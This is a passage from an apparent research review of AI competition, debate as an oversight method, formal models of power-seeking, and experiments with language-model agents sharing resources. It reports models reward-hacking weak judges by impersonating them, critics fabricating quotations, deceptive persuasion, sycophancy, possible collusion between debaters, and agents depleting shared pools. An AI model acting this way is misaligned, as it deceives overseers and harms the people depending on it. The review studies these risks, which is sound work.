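The latest experiments have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technology. After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only moderately better than guessing. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

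Skilled rhetoric also wins votes for the wrong side. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so less carefully chosen tricks might have a smaller effect. The study also doesn't show what would happen if both sides used tricks. The effects might cancel, but both debaters would have reason to put effort into tricks.

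In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied AI judges of code and logic puzzles. One system proposed a solution and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. The critic didn't help in the other two, where it was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and judges checked much less once a critic was involved. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing beyond the critic's first statement.

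Debate may matter more during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems with a weaker AI as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, often by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic that won whenever the model lost, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave an accuracy of 77.3%.

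In early runs without a word limit, the critic also learned to cheat, winning almost every time by writing long criticisms, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

### Training models to win audiences

Competition for approval can also increase deception. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news event, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

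The table shows results for the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50%. Another AI model identified the false claims.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
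| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims increased even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One sales pitch invented a silicone case, and one post raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. The campaign statements used more populist language, and the social media posts encouraged harmful behaviour more often. When real people compared the Llama model's sales pitches, they chose the trained version 520 times out of 925.

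The percentage increases make the changes sound larger than they are. The widely quoted 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's change from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The abstract pairs 6.3% more sales with 14% more deceptive marketing, but those figures come from two different training methods. Winning an audience also did not always require more lies, since Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

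### When the audience can check

El and Zou's simulated audience saw the two messages but not the product description or news article behind them. Neither side could respond to the other's message, so the model faced no penalty for inventing a silicone case. Kenton and colleagues' solver also learned to deceive when it only had to please a judge, and adding an opponent that gained by exposing mistakes limited the deception. But an opponent helps only if the judge can tell real mistakes from invented ones. When the researchers weakened their judge, the opponent began to fabricate quotations, and the judge often accepted them.

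How people check an AI's answers matters as well as how often they check. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company that wants its AI to look as reliable as advertised to a user who doesn't know how reliable it is. Under these conditions, no pattern of checking makes honest answers the company's best policy. If the user checks all answers equally often, the company does best when its AI exaggerates how far the truth is from what the user believes. If the user checks surprising answers much more often, the company does best when its AI flatters the user's beliefs at least some of the time. The model has only one company, but a rival adviser could help by pointing out an unsurprising answer that deserves a check.

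### Biases that do not cancel

Collina and colleagues imagine a doctor whose AI advisers each favour their own company's drugs. Suppose each of two advisers values its company's drug at 0.4 more than the drug is worth to the patient. Averaging their goals adds 0.2 to the value of each drug, which doesn't affect the choice between them. But if prescribing no drug is also an option, the average overvalues both drugs by 0.2 relative to that option. The best choice of *c* leaves ε at 0.1, so the patient could lose up to 0.2.

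Such a loss can persist without any agreement between the advisers. Suppose the two drugs are equally good, and the doctor prescribes each half the time unless someone shows that the patient needs neither. Each adviser then expects to gain 0.2 from its bias. If an unnecessary drug costs the patient 0.15, an adviser that spoke up would give up 0.2 to gain 0.15, so both stay silent. If ten companies competed this way, each adviser would expect only 0.04 from its bias and would speak up.

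Adding advisers doesn't help if they all have the same bias. In a problem with ten actions and ten possible sets of facts, Collina and colleagues' formula implies that 415 advisers would bring ε down to 0.1 with 95% probability. That calculation assumes their errors are independent and average to zero. Only a few companies build the leading systems, and they use similar data and methods, so their errors probably overlap.

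Flattery may be one such shared bias. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. Users trusted flattering models more, which gives developers little reason to change them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) is more reassuring. AI advice made people more accurate on average where there was a correct answer, and the study found little evidence that market forces or users' choices were making flattery more harmful.

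### Advisers that work together

A Nash equilibrium rules out only the gains that one player could make by acting alone, so collusion might undermine these guarantees. It would not do so in the court case, because the prosecution adviser gains 2/3 by telling the truth and the defence adviser loses only 1/3, so the defence adviser couldn't offer enough to keep it quiet. Since their payoffs add up to the judge's, two advisers that shared their gains would do best by helping the judge. Collusion is more dangerous when the advisers want something that the user doesn't, as in the alliances against humans that Ruthenis describes.

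Two debaters cannot both gain from the verdict, because one wins whatever the other loses. But they are copies of one system and may share a goal outside the debate, such as getting humans to trust that system with more power. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) warns that debate's safety guarantees could fail if the debaters coordinate well enough to act as a single player.

Kenton and colleagues came close to testing this when they told both the solver and the critic to steer a weakened judge towards wrong verdicts. As training rewarded each for winning, the solver stopped following its instructions and became about as accurate as it would have been without them. The critic, however, kept inventing errors that the judge believed. The researchers call this a relatively mild test, and they have not yet tried it on models that learned to mislead during training.

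## What each model assumes about power and resources

Computing power and money are easy to measure, add up and transfer. Influence over the final outcome may have none of these properties, yet most models of AI competition need to treat it as a single quantity. They represent it in five main ways: as a number of equal players, a stock of resources, average success over many goals, flexible influence, or the harm one agent could do to another. Even in small examples, these measures can rank the same agents' power differently.

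### Counting players and counting resources

*Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* measures a coalition's size by the number of players in it. Players are easy to add up because they can all take the same actions. Models of contests and growth instead use a stock of resources, which an agent can invest, lose or give away.

The power or resources a model assigns to an AI system don't have to match the system's influence. Suppose four systems hold 3, 4, 5 and 10 units of power, and any group with more than half of the 22 units can decide a question. The strongest system can win with any one partner, and the other three can win together. The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, counts the winning groups that would lose if a given system left. The strongest system has six such groups and each of the others has two. The strongest therefore has half of the voting power and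 each of the others has a sixth, so the system with 5 units has no more voting power than the system with 3. If the weakest system gave one unit to the system with 5, none of these shares would change.

The rules of the game matter as much as the resources each system holds. In the game that Acemoglu and colleagues studied, a majority can permanently expel the other players, and the system with 10 units ends up with nothing.

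*Beyond Ability* (2026) points out that indices like Banzhaf's measure influence over a whole game, while an agent may control some outcomes and be powerless over others. It defines an agent as having "full inability" over an event when the agent can force neither the event nor its opposite. An AI might control a data centre's budget and still have full inability over whether the operators can switch the AI off. The paper proposes full inability as a safety condition for matters that no single AI should decide. The condition doesn't guarantee a good result, because someone else still has to bring that result about.

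### Resources as a wider choice of actions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) builds a model on the idea that resources are useful because of what they let their owner do.

1. The world consists of separate regions, each in some state.
2. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions. The actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it puts there.
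3. An action changes the region's state, and may use up resources or produce new ones.
4. The agent chooses the plan with the best final result, which it finds by adding up how much it values the state of each region.

In this model, extra resources never take away an option, so they can't make the agent worse off. Some plans also return the resources they use, as when solar panels generate the energy it took to build them. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in a certain region, but such a plan there would provide resources that let it achieve something better elsewhere than it could without the region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that every optimal plan then extracts resources from the region. This remains true if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the difference in value, to the agent, between the region's best and worst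 states.

One example is a world made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it for one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares only about region G, which reads 0000, while humans live in region H, which they like to keep at 0110. If the agent leaves H alone, the best it can do is burn two bits of G to flip the other two, which gives it two 1s. If it burns all of H, it can flip every bit of G and get four. It would spare H only if it valued the intact human pattern at more than two 1s. An agent that also wanted 1s in H would not help the humans much, because their pattern has two 0s and any optimal plan would leave at most one.

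The model also implies that a powerful AI system would have reason to take Earth's energy even though space holds far more, unless taking it used more energy than it yielded. Each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. This counts against the view that such systems would leave humans alone because energy is more plentiful in space. The agent would trade with humans only while trade brought in more than force.

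The model's weakness is its treatment of opponents. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that it includes other agents only as parts of regions whose behaviour the agent can predict. The humans in H cannot form an alliance or respond to the agent's plans. If they could commit to burning H as soon as the agent entered, the agent would gain nothing by entering. Opponents also undermine the premise that more resources never hurt, since in Acemoglu and colleagues' game the system with 10 units would have been safer with 4.5.

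### Average success over many goals

POWER is an average over many goals, so someone has to choose which goals to include and how to weight them. The measure also mixes ability with luck, so an agent that is permanently switched off still has a POWER of 1/2 when rewards are random.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) sets conditions for a measure of power. The measure must track the ability to change outcomes, and it must be zero for an adviser whose messages change nothing. It also must not depend on a distribution of goals, which the paper calls "the known weak point of the power-seeking theorems". The paper can do without a distribution because it assumes that the human has one fixed goal.

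Empowerment, another measure of power, ignores whether anyone would want the states an agent can bring about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) compares it with a measure built from a person's chances of attaining each of many goals. In simulated random environments, the two measures were correlated "but far from interchangeable".

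Two measures of power can consider the same goals and the same chances of attaining them, but combine those chances differently. Suppose one person has a 50% chance of attaining each of two goals, while another has a 90% chance of attaining one and a 10% chance of attaining the other. A simple average rates them equally. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) requires a measure to rate the second person higher, because that person can more reliably attain one of the goals.

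That paper also requires a person's power to add up across games that don't affect each other. Someone who can freely pick one of 4 outcomes in one game and one of 8 in another has 32 combinations to choose from, or 2 + 3 = 5 bits. The measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) adds up in a similar way, but only if people are fully rational and the game splits into independent parts. Rivals for the same electricity are not playing independent games. Stavrianos proved that in a constant-sum game, the players' POWER adds up to the amount they are competing for only at a Nash equilibrium.

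### Two options that cannot be ranked

Tarsney asks how much a notion of power can predict about an agent whose goals are unknown. He makes three assumptions about the agent's goals: no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it wants, it isn't indifferent among all outcomes, and every other way of valuing the outcomes is possible. He allows any distribution of goals that meets these assumptions.

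Under these assumptions, if one situation lets the agent bring about everything that another does, and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first improves on the second in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, nearly every agent will choose it. Most real choices involve harder comparisons because they open some possibilities and close others.

Take a decision tree with three possible outcomes, where the agent first chooses between two branches.

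- **Block.** The agent rules out one outcome of its choice. The other two then have a probability of 1/2 each.
- **Boost.** The agent picks one outcome to favour. That outcome has a probability of 3/5, and the other two have 1/5 each.

The table shows what each branch is worth to two kinds of agent.

| Agent | Value of the three outcomes | Block | Boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1, 1, 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
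| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that is easy to please chooses Block because it mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please chooses Boost. If nearly all agents were of one kind, a ranking that put the other kind's favourite first would usually be wrong. Tarsney used trees like this to prove that no complete ranking of situations guarantees that an agent with unknown goals is at least as likely to choose a higher-ranked situation as a lower-ranked one.

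Averaging over possible goals ranks the two branches, but the order depends on how common each goal is. If the value of each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1, Block is worth 0.625 on average and Boost 0.6. If nearly every agent is hard to please, Boost is worth about 0.6 and Block about 0.5. So if one AI system can veto a project and another can promote one, there may be no answer to which is more powerful until someone specifies the systems' goals.

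An agent's choice is easier to predict when it could gain near-absolute power. Suppose a third branch lets the agent bring about any outcome with certainty. That is worth 1 to both kinds of agent, and near-certainty is worth almost as much. Neither would turn the branch down if it had no downside. But if an attempt to take it could fail and leave the agent with an outcome worth 0, the two agents differ. The hard-to-please agent, which can get 0.6 from Boost, should try if its chance of success is above 60%. The easy-to-please agent already gets 1 from Block, so it has no reason to take any risk. Tarsney makes the same exception for agents whose prospects are already very good or for whom seeking power has serious downsides.

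### Influence for goals not yet chosen

Unlike POWER, Christiano's flexible influence depends on the goals its holder might settle on later, so a measure that starts from one fixed goal can't capture it.

The choice between Block and Boost shows a limit to Christiano's suggestion that an aligned AI could fall back on a strategy that helps with many long-term goals. An AI that has no idea whether its user will be easy or hard to please has no basis for choosing, while a rival that knows its own goal can choose at once. The problem is small when the AIs compete for money or computing power that anyone can use for any purpose, and larger when gaining one kind of influence means giving up another.

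### The harm a teammate could do

A measure of what an agent can achieve may miss how badly others depend on it. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measured this dependence directly. They define one agent's power over another as the difference between two quantities:

- the reward the second agent can expect if the first behaves as usual;
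- the reward it can expect if the first takes the most harmful action available for one step and then goes back to normal.

The measure compares how the first agent's possible actions would affect the second. If every action would leave the second agent 10 points worse off, the first has no power over it, because the loss is unavoidable.

Li and Dennis wanted to train teams in which no member depends too much on another, so they take the partner's power to reduce an agent's reward, multiply it by a weight λ, and subtract the result from that reward. In their simplest example, a risky action earns 3 if the partner cooperates and 0 if the partner turns hostile, while a safe action always earns 2. With the penalty, the risky action is worth 3 − 3λ, so the agent prefers the safe one when λ is above 1/3. The threshold would be the same if there were no penalty but the partner had a probability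 λ of turning hostile.

They used this equivalence to prove that every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium in which all agents balance reward against power. Nash's theorem doesn't cover the case directly, because the penalty makes an agent's payoff depend on the strategies themselves. The penalty also has to apply in every state. If it applied only at the start, agents would go back to trusting a teammate after its first failure, as though it could not fail again.

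They tested two ways of training such agents. One, called SBPR, occasionally replaces a teammate's action with a harmful one, so that the agent learns to cope. The other, PRIM, calculates at every step how much harm the teammate could do and subtracts a penalty for that harm from the agent's reward.

The main tests used a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. One agent could fetch only onions and the other only tomatoes, and each soup needed three of the same ingredient. The agents shared a nearby pot, and each also had a private pot further away. The pair could make 9 soups if one agent used the shared pot, but the other could then ruin a soup by adding the wrong ingredient. If both used their private pots, they made 8. In a second version, mixing ingredients caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000 points. The table shows the harm each agent was exposed to, summed over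 all the steps of a game.

| Version | Training | Task reward | Harm possible to each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Reward only | 104.9 | 217 and 204 |
| Ordinary | SBPR | 94.2 | 118 and 71 |
| Ordinary | PRIM | 94.4 | 86 and 77 |
| Explosive | Reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 and 242,364 |
| Explosive | SBPR | 105.0 | 297,351 and 78,370 |
| Explosive | PRIM | 94.2 | 138 and 132 |

PRIM reduced the reward by about a tenth and removed most of the danger in both versions. SBPR failed in the explosive version because λ was only 0.0001, which made harmful actions too rare in training for the agents to learn much from them. PRIM needs a simulator that can go back and try a different action, which is rarely available outside a game.

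The measure covers only one hostile step by one agent. If a server fails only when two agents both switch off its power supply, neither has any power over its users under this definition, though together they could cut everyone off. Li and Dennis also ran their teamwork experiments only with agents that shared a reward.

When applied to rivals, the harm measure shows how exposed an agent is to a partner that might turn on it, but not how far a rival already dominates it. In the contest over computing power, if both systems hold back, each gets 0.50 and could take another 0.25 from the other by pressing, so each has a power of 0.25 over the other. These two harms add up to 0.50, exactly the amount by which total POWER exceeds the stock they are competing for. Once both press, each is already doing its worst, and the measure falls to zero for both. It would still be zero if A owned the data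 centres and took 70%.

### From useful power to power at any cost

A measure of power can show at most that power would be useful. An agent that wanted to save the whales, for example, would have reason to put itself in a good position to do so, which would increase its POWER. Thorstad argues that forecasting catastrophe requires the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

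Thorstad uses an imaginary place called Dreamland to illustrate a further problem with theorems that count options. Suppose an agent can let itself be switched off, which leads to one permanent state, or enter a room where it can choose between two. With random rewards, its POWER is 1/2 if it is off and 2/3 in the room. Thorstad then adds Dreamland, which has nine states that the agent can move between but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. Its POWER there is 9/10. If most agents preferred more states, developers could make them harmless by offering them Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would see that the nine states are much the same, the fact that shutdown is a single state is little evidence of whether it would resist being switched off.

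This is a strong objection to any measure that depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. It is weaker against the case where an all-purpose resource improves an agent's prospects whatever its goal, because that result requires no counting.

Thorstad also doubts that counting possible goals shows which ones an agent is likely to have. Someone who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could in principle have had the two values reversed, but that doesn't mean the person ever came close to being a robber. Training might make some goals just as unlikely for an AI. He reports that GPT-4o refused, in a hypothetical case, to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and he takes this as evidence that language models understand such matters. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do if it could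 gain real power.

Tarsney assumes we know less about an agent's goals. If nobody knows them, a built-in dislike of power is no more likely than a built-in liking for it, so the usefulness of power could still make the agent more likely than not to seek it. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough reason to worry. Thorstad puts the burden of proof on people who predict catastrophe, whereas Tarsney treats not knowing an agent's goals as a reason for concern.

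### Why a share of influence is not a share of value

Even a perfect measure of influence would not show how much an agent gets of what it cares about. The conclusion that humans would keep 99% of the influence means they would get 99% of the possible value only if value rises in proportion to influence and they don't care what the other side does.

Suppose the value of a share of influence is the square root of that share, so the first resources add the most value. If all the influence is worth 1, a quarter of it is worth 0.50. A guaranteed half is worth 0.71, while a coin toss for everything is worth 0.50 on average, even though the expected share is the same.

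The total value that A and B get also need not be fixed. Suppose there are two equal regions of space, and A places 80% of its value on one while B places 80% on the other. If they split both regions evenly, each gets 50% of what it wants. If they trade so that each controls the region it prefers, each gets 80% without gaining any space.

What others do with their share of resources can matter more than the size of that share. If an AI used 1% of all resources to create suffering that humans considered 100 times as bad, per unit of resources, as their own use was good, it would cancel out everything humans achieved with the other 99%.

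### The main models compared

The table lists the main models' assumptions. "Open" means that the model's conclusion doesn't depend on the point or that the model leaves it out.

| Model | Players | Form of power | Symmetric | Fixed total | Returns to size | Knowledge of rivals' strategies | Commitment | Can rivals be eliminated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-sum games | Any number, in coalitions | Head count | Yes | Yes | Open | Majority knows minority's policy | Within coalitions | Open |
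| POWER theorem | Any number, with private goals | Average success over goals | Open | Yes | Open | Others' strategies taken as given | None | Open |
| Grid experiments | One human, one AI | Average success over goals | No | No | Open | AI learns against the human's policy | None | No |
| Tullock contest | Two or more | Resources committed | Yes | Yes | Set by γ | Open | None | If the winner takes all |
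| Accelerating growth | Countries or companies | Economic output | Same growth rule | No | Rising | Open | Open | No |
| First strike | Leader and laggard | Speed of attack and defence | No | Open | Open | Timing may be uncertain | None | Yes |
| Coalitions that expel members | Any number | Fixed stock for each player | Same rules, unequal stocks | Yes | Majority can take all | Players foresee each other's moves | None | Yes, for good |
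| Attack or ignore | Humans and one AI | Ability to attack | Yes | No | Open | Payoffs known | Small contracts only | Yes |
| Bargaining under unequal ability | Humans and one AI | What each gets without a deal | No | No | Open | Fallbacks known | Needed for a lasting deal | Open |
| Resources as actions | One agent | Set of resources | No | No | More never hurts | World is predictable | None | Only as parts of regions |
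| Teams that limit harm | Two or more teammates | Harm possible in one step | Open | No | Open | Agents train together | None | No |
| Competing advisers | One user, several advisers | Effect on the user's choice | No | No | Open | User sees the advisers' rules | Advisers bound to their rules | No |

The result for unit-sum games assumes symmetry, since a majority that copies a minority's policy keeps its share only if the same actions work equally well for both. The POWER theorem depends on the total being fixed. The conflict in Harris and Suo's grid depends on goals that concern both agents' positions and on a human who never adapts to the trained AI. In a Tullock contest, γ determines whether a lead grows. A leading economy can outgrow other economies only if growth speeds up with size and its technology doesn't spread too fast. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's leader wins only if its attack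 is ready before the laggard has caught up and built a defence.

Several of the other results depend on whether the players can make binding promises. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the weaker players remove the strongest because it can't commit to sparing them afterwards. In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans and AI attack each other because no one can enforce a peace treaty. Trade helps by making peace worth more than a successful attack. In Mohseni's bargaining model, a binding promise could preserve the human share, but the size of that share depends on how much the AI still needs people when it makes the promise. In Collina and colleagues' model, AI advisers serve the user only if some weighted average of their goals is close to the user's and none of them can abandon the rule it has committed to.

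The decisive assumption in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model is that the environment doesn't act against the agent. In Li and Dennis's model, it is that a teammate is hostile for only one step. None of the twelve models combines increasing returns, the elimination of rivals and binding commitments between rivals, although a contest between real AI systems could involve all three.

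## What language-model agents do when they compete

The players in these models are abstract, and their behavior follows from the mathematics. Researchers have begun to run experiments that use language models as the players. Each language-model agent reads a description of its situation, often exchanges messages with the other agents, and then decides what to do. These experiments can show whether such agents behave as a game-theoretic model assumes, though most test only one or two assumptions.

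### When one agent starts richer

If influence stays in proportion to resources, an agent that starts with 27% of the money should get about 27% of what the money buys. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe et al., 2026) comes closest to testing this. In it, five coding agents shared one computer. Each had to rebuild a program from its executable file and documentation before a deadline, and could run or test code only during its own turns. The agents bid credits for turns, could send each other private messages, and then voted on the order. In one version, one agent started with 1,500 credits, or 27% of the total, and the other four started with 1,000 each.

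The table shows how often the richer agent got the first turn when the agents ran on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model.

| Credits it had left | Rounds | Got the first turn | Average bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 66% | 78 | 45% | 472 |
| 33% to 66% | 28 | 25% | 239 |
| Less than 33% | 28 | 11% | 81 |

The richer agent went first in 34% of all rounds, somewhat more than its share of the credits. But it spent heavily at the start, and once its credits ran low it went first less than 20% of the time, the rate an even split would give. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, the richer agent kept its lead, going first in 84% of rounds while its budget was nearly full and still in 53% when it had little left.

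The same head start therefore faded for one model and lasted for the other. In a Tullock contest with these budgets, the richer agent would win 27% of the time at γ = 1, 46% at γ = 3 and 94% at γ = 10. How the agents chose to spend mattered about as much as a large change in γ would.

Neither result is much evidence about compounding, because credits bought time on the computer but that time didn't earn more credits. A lead could last or shrink, but it couldn't produce a larger lead as it does in the growth models. The other agents also got later turns, so the agent that went first didn't get the whole prize.

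### Promises that nobody enforces

Some of the coding agents in the same experiment kept their promises even when this put them at a disadvantage, although they had no way to bind themselves. One gave up a better turn to honour an earlier deal, explaining that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". In Acemoglu and colleagues' game, where players also can't bind themselves, they never trust a promise that its maker will later benefit from breaking.

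GLM-5.3 agents formed coalitions in 27% of rounds and traded favours in 18%, but both figures fell to zero when Kumar and colleagues removed the agents' memory of earlier rounds. This fits the standard theory of repeated games, in which players keep promises because they expect to meet again. Late in a run, these arrangements could break down into bidding wars. The experiment's design may be partly responsible, because the reports agents wrote after each task encouraged them to drop any strategy that hadn't completed the task.

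Some coalitions excluded other agents. GLM-5.2 agents favoured a partner over a rival with a similar claim in 6% of rounds, and Claude Opus 5 agents did so in 2%. Older and cheaper models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, formed no coalitions. The richer GPT-5.6 Luna agent therefore kept its lead in a group with no alliance against it. Two models are too few to establish a connection between coalitions and whether a lead lasts, and Kumar and colleagues attribute the GLM-5.3 agent's fading lead to poor spending.

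### Contests with equal starts

Experiments with language models in Colonel Blotto and the board game Diplomacy can't show whether a lead lasts, because they kept the starting position fixed and none gave one side a larger budget. Both games seem well suited to testing this. In *Not Yet* (2026), Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues ran Blotto tournaments in which every entrant divided 100 campaign trips among nine states. *Skill Issue* (2026) gave each model 20 units to divide among three fields. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), models played France in 20 games against identical opponents.

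Experiments with language models can test the assumption that contestants with equal resources will use them equally well. When Dagaev and colleagues added language models to a field of about 200 people, people took all of the top ten places. The best human entries concentrated on several states without abandoning the rest, while the models tended to divide their resources in simpler, more stereotyped ways. Entries closed in November 2025, so the result is a poor guide to current models.

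In *DipLLM* (2025), a language model trained for Diplomacy controlled one of the seven powers, and copies of another AI system controlled the other six. The trained model got 23.0% of the score, compared with an equal share of 14.3%. This is consistent with Christiano's argument, which assumes that the majority has AI systems as capable as its rival's. The result suggests how much a majority could lose if its systems were less capable.

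### How shares spread apart

Competitors who start equal can end up unequal, even if they are equally skilled. *Science Utopia?* (2026) describes three simulated research worlds, each with 5,000 language-model researchers who competed for funding. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one party has nearly everything, rose from about 0.04 to 0.36 over ten simulated years. Yet a separate analysis did not detect any tendency for funding to attract more funding. Luck can produce this kind of inequality, as it does in a series of Tullock contests at γ = 1, so growing inequality alone doesn't show that having influence helps an agent gain more.

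*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) provides better evidence of snowballing because its experiment varied the suspected cause. Agents recommended songs either independently or after seeing what others had chosen. Across 13 populations of agents, the average Gini coefficient of the songs' market shares was 0.446 when the agents chose independently, 0.706 when they had weak information about others' choices, and 0.794 when the information was stronger. In a comparable experiment with people, the coefficient rose less, by 0.153 and 0.311. Models that reason before answering were less prone to snowballing than people were, and other models were more prone to it. However, the market shares belonged to songs, which can't use their popularity to hold back rivals.

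### Unequal rights over a shared pool

The rules can also give one agent an advantage, which breaks the symmetry that Taylor's theorem needs. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Each could take up to $30 a round. Whatever they left then doubled, up to $120, but the pool was lost for good if less than $12 remained. An agent's payoff in each round was a third of what it took plus a quarter of what was left.

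Borah compared this equal version with three others. In one, a "boss" chose last, after seeing what the others had taken. In another, a "king" chose last and could take everything that remained. In the harshest version, the king also told the others how large the pool was and could lie about it.

Suppose the other three take $15 each. A king who also takes $15 gets a payoff of 20 and leaves $60, which grows back to $120. Over twelve rounds, his payoffs add up to 240. A king who takes all the remaining $75 gets a payoff of 25 once and ends the game. If Thompson is right that a patient AI would rather tax people than rob them, we would expect the king to show restraint, at least until the last round.

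Most kings were not restrained. Across eleven models, the share of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds fell by an average of 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie. With GPT-5, the pool always survived among equals but lasted only 3.8 rounds on average under a king, and the group's total payoff fell from 925 to 185. A game-theoretic model that treats the total payoff as fixed would leave out most of that loss.

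When Borah asked six of the models whether taking the maximum at once or a sustainable amount would yield more over several rounds, they answered correctly at least 92% of the time, so the kings' mistake was apparently not one of arithmetic. One of the six was GPT-4o-mini, whose kings took about 96% of what remained and ended the game in the first round. Thompson's argument requires an AI that acts on its long-term interest, and here identifying that interest was not enough to make a model act on it. But GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash sustained the pool in every run with an honest king. In one run that Borah describes in detail, GPT-4o's king took little until the final round and then took a large share, as a patient ruler would.

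Borah ran each version only five times per model. The agents also couldn't talk, punish a greedy king or form a coalition, any of which might have changed the result.

### When capacity is scarce

Christiano expects groups to approach efficient outcomes over time. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that whether more sophisticated agents got there sooner depended on how scarce the resource was.

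Seven agents repeatedly chose whether to try to use a shared resource or hold back.

1. Each agent's language model read the numbers of agents that had tried in recent rounds and predicted the next number.
2. A program turned the prediction into a probability of trying, and the agent acted on it.
3. If no more agents tried than the resource could serve, each agent that tried scored 1 and each that held back lost 1.
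4. If too many tried, the system overloaded and the scores were reversed.

The simplest agents tossed identical weighted coins. More elaborate groups combined different language models or learned from wins and losses, and some also sorted themselves into "tribes" of agents with similar habits. When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, the coin-tossers overloaded it least. When it could serve more than about 60%, groups that combined different models with learning almost never overloaded it.

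This happens because learning agents stop acting independently. With tribes, the seven agents usually split into two blocs of three and one agent on its own. A bloc of three fits if the resource can serve four agents, but causes an overload if it can serve only two. Under scarcity, tribes still did less harm than learning without them, because they kept all seven agents from trying to use the resource at once. When capacity was plentiful, tribes made results slightly worse.

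When the system had room for only one agent, the tribal group overloaded it 91.5% of the time, while seven coin-tossers would do so only about 26% of the time. The comparison favors the coin-tossers, though, because Johnson set their probability of trying to exactly the capacity divided by the number of agents, and real agents might not have that information.

Johnson also reports that some individuals "profit handsomely" from this failure. In the tribal group with room for one, agents that followed their model's prediction won 84.2% of the time. But the scoring also counts staying out of an overloaded system as a win. Only 8.5% of rounds had no overload, so these agents must have won at least three quarters of all rounds by holding back. In those rounds they avoided losses but did not capture the resource, so the wins aren't influence in the sense that matters for a contest between AI systems.

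The "intelligence" in the title means variety, learning and group formation. The language models were tiny by current standards, with 124 to 410 million parameters, and separate code imposed the tribes. Johnson mentions other work in which larger models, including GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse than small ones in the same game.

### Changing what the agents value

Thorstad and the people he criticises disagree about whether rivalry comes from the situation or from the agents' goals. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) held the situation constant and changed the agents' values in *Human Values Matter*. They placed 25 copies of GPT-4o as residents of a simulated community with three factories. Every day, each resident used about one unit of resources and chose where to work. Residents could also explore, send messages, give resources away or attack each other. Any resident that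 ran out of resources left the community for good.

The setting makes some conflict likely. If the factories were equally large and the residents spread out evenly, the factories would produce about 17 units a day, but the residents would need 25.

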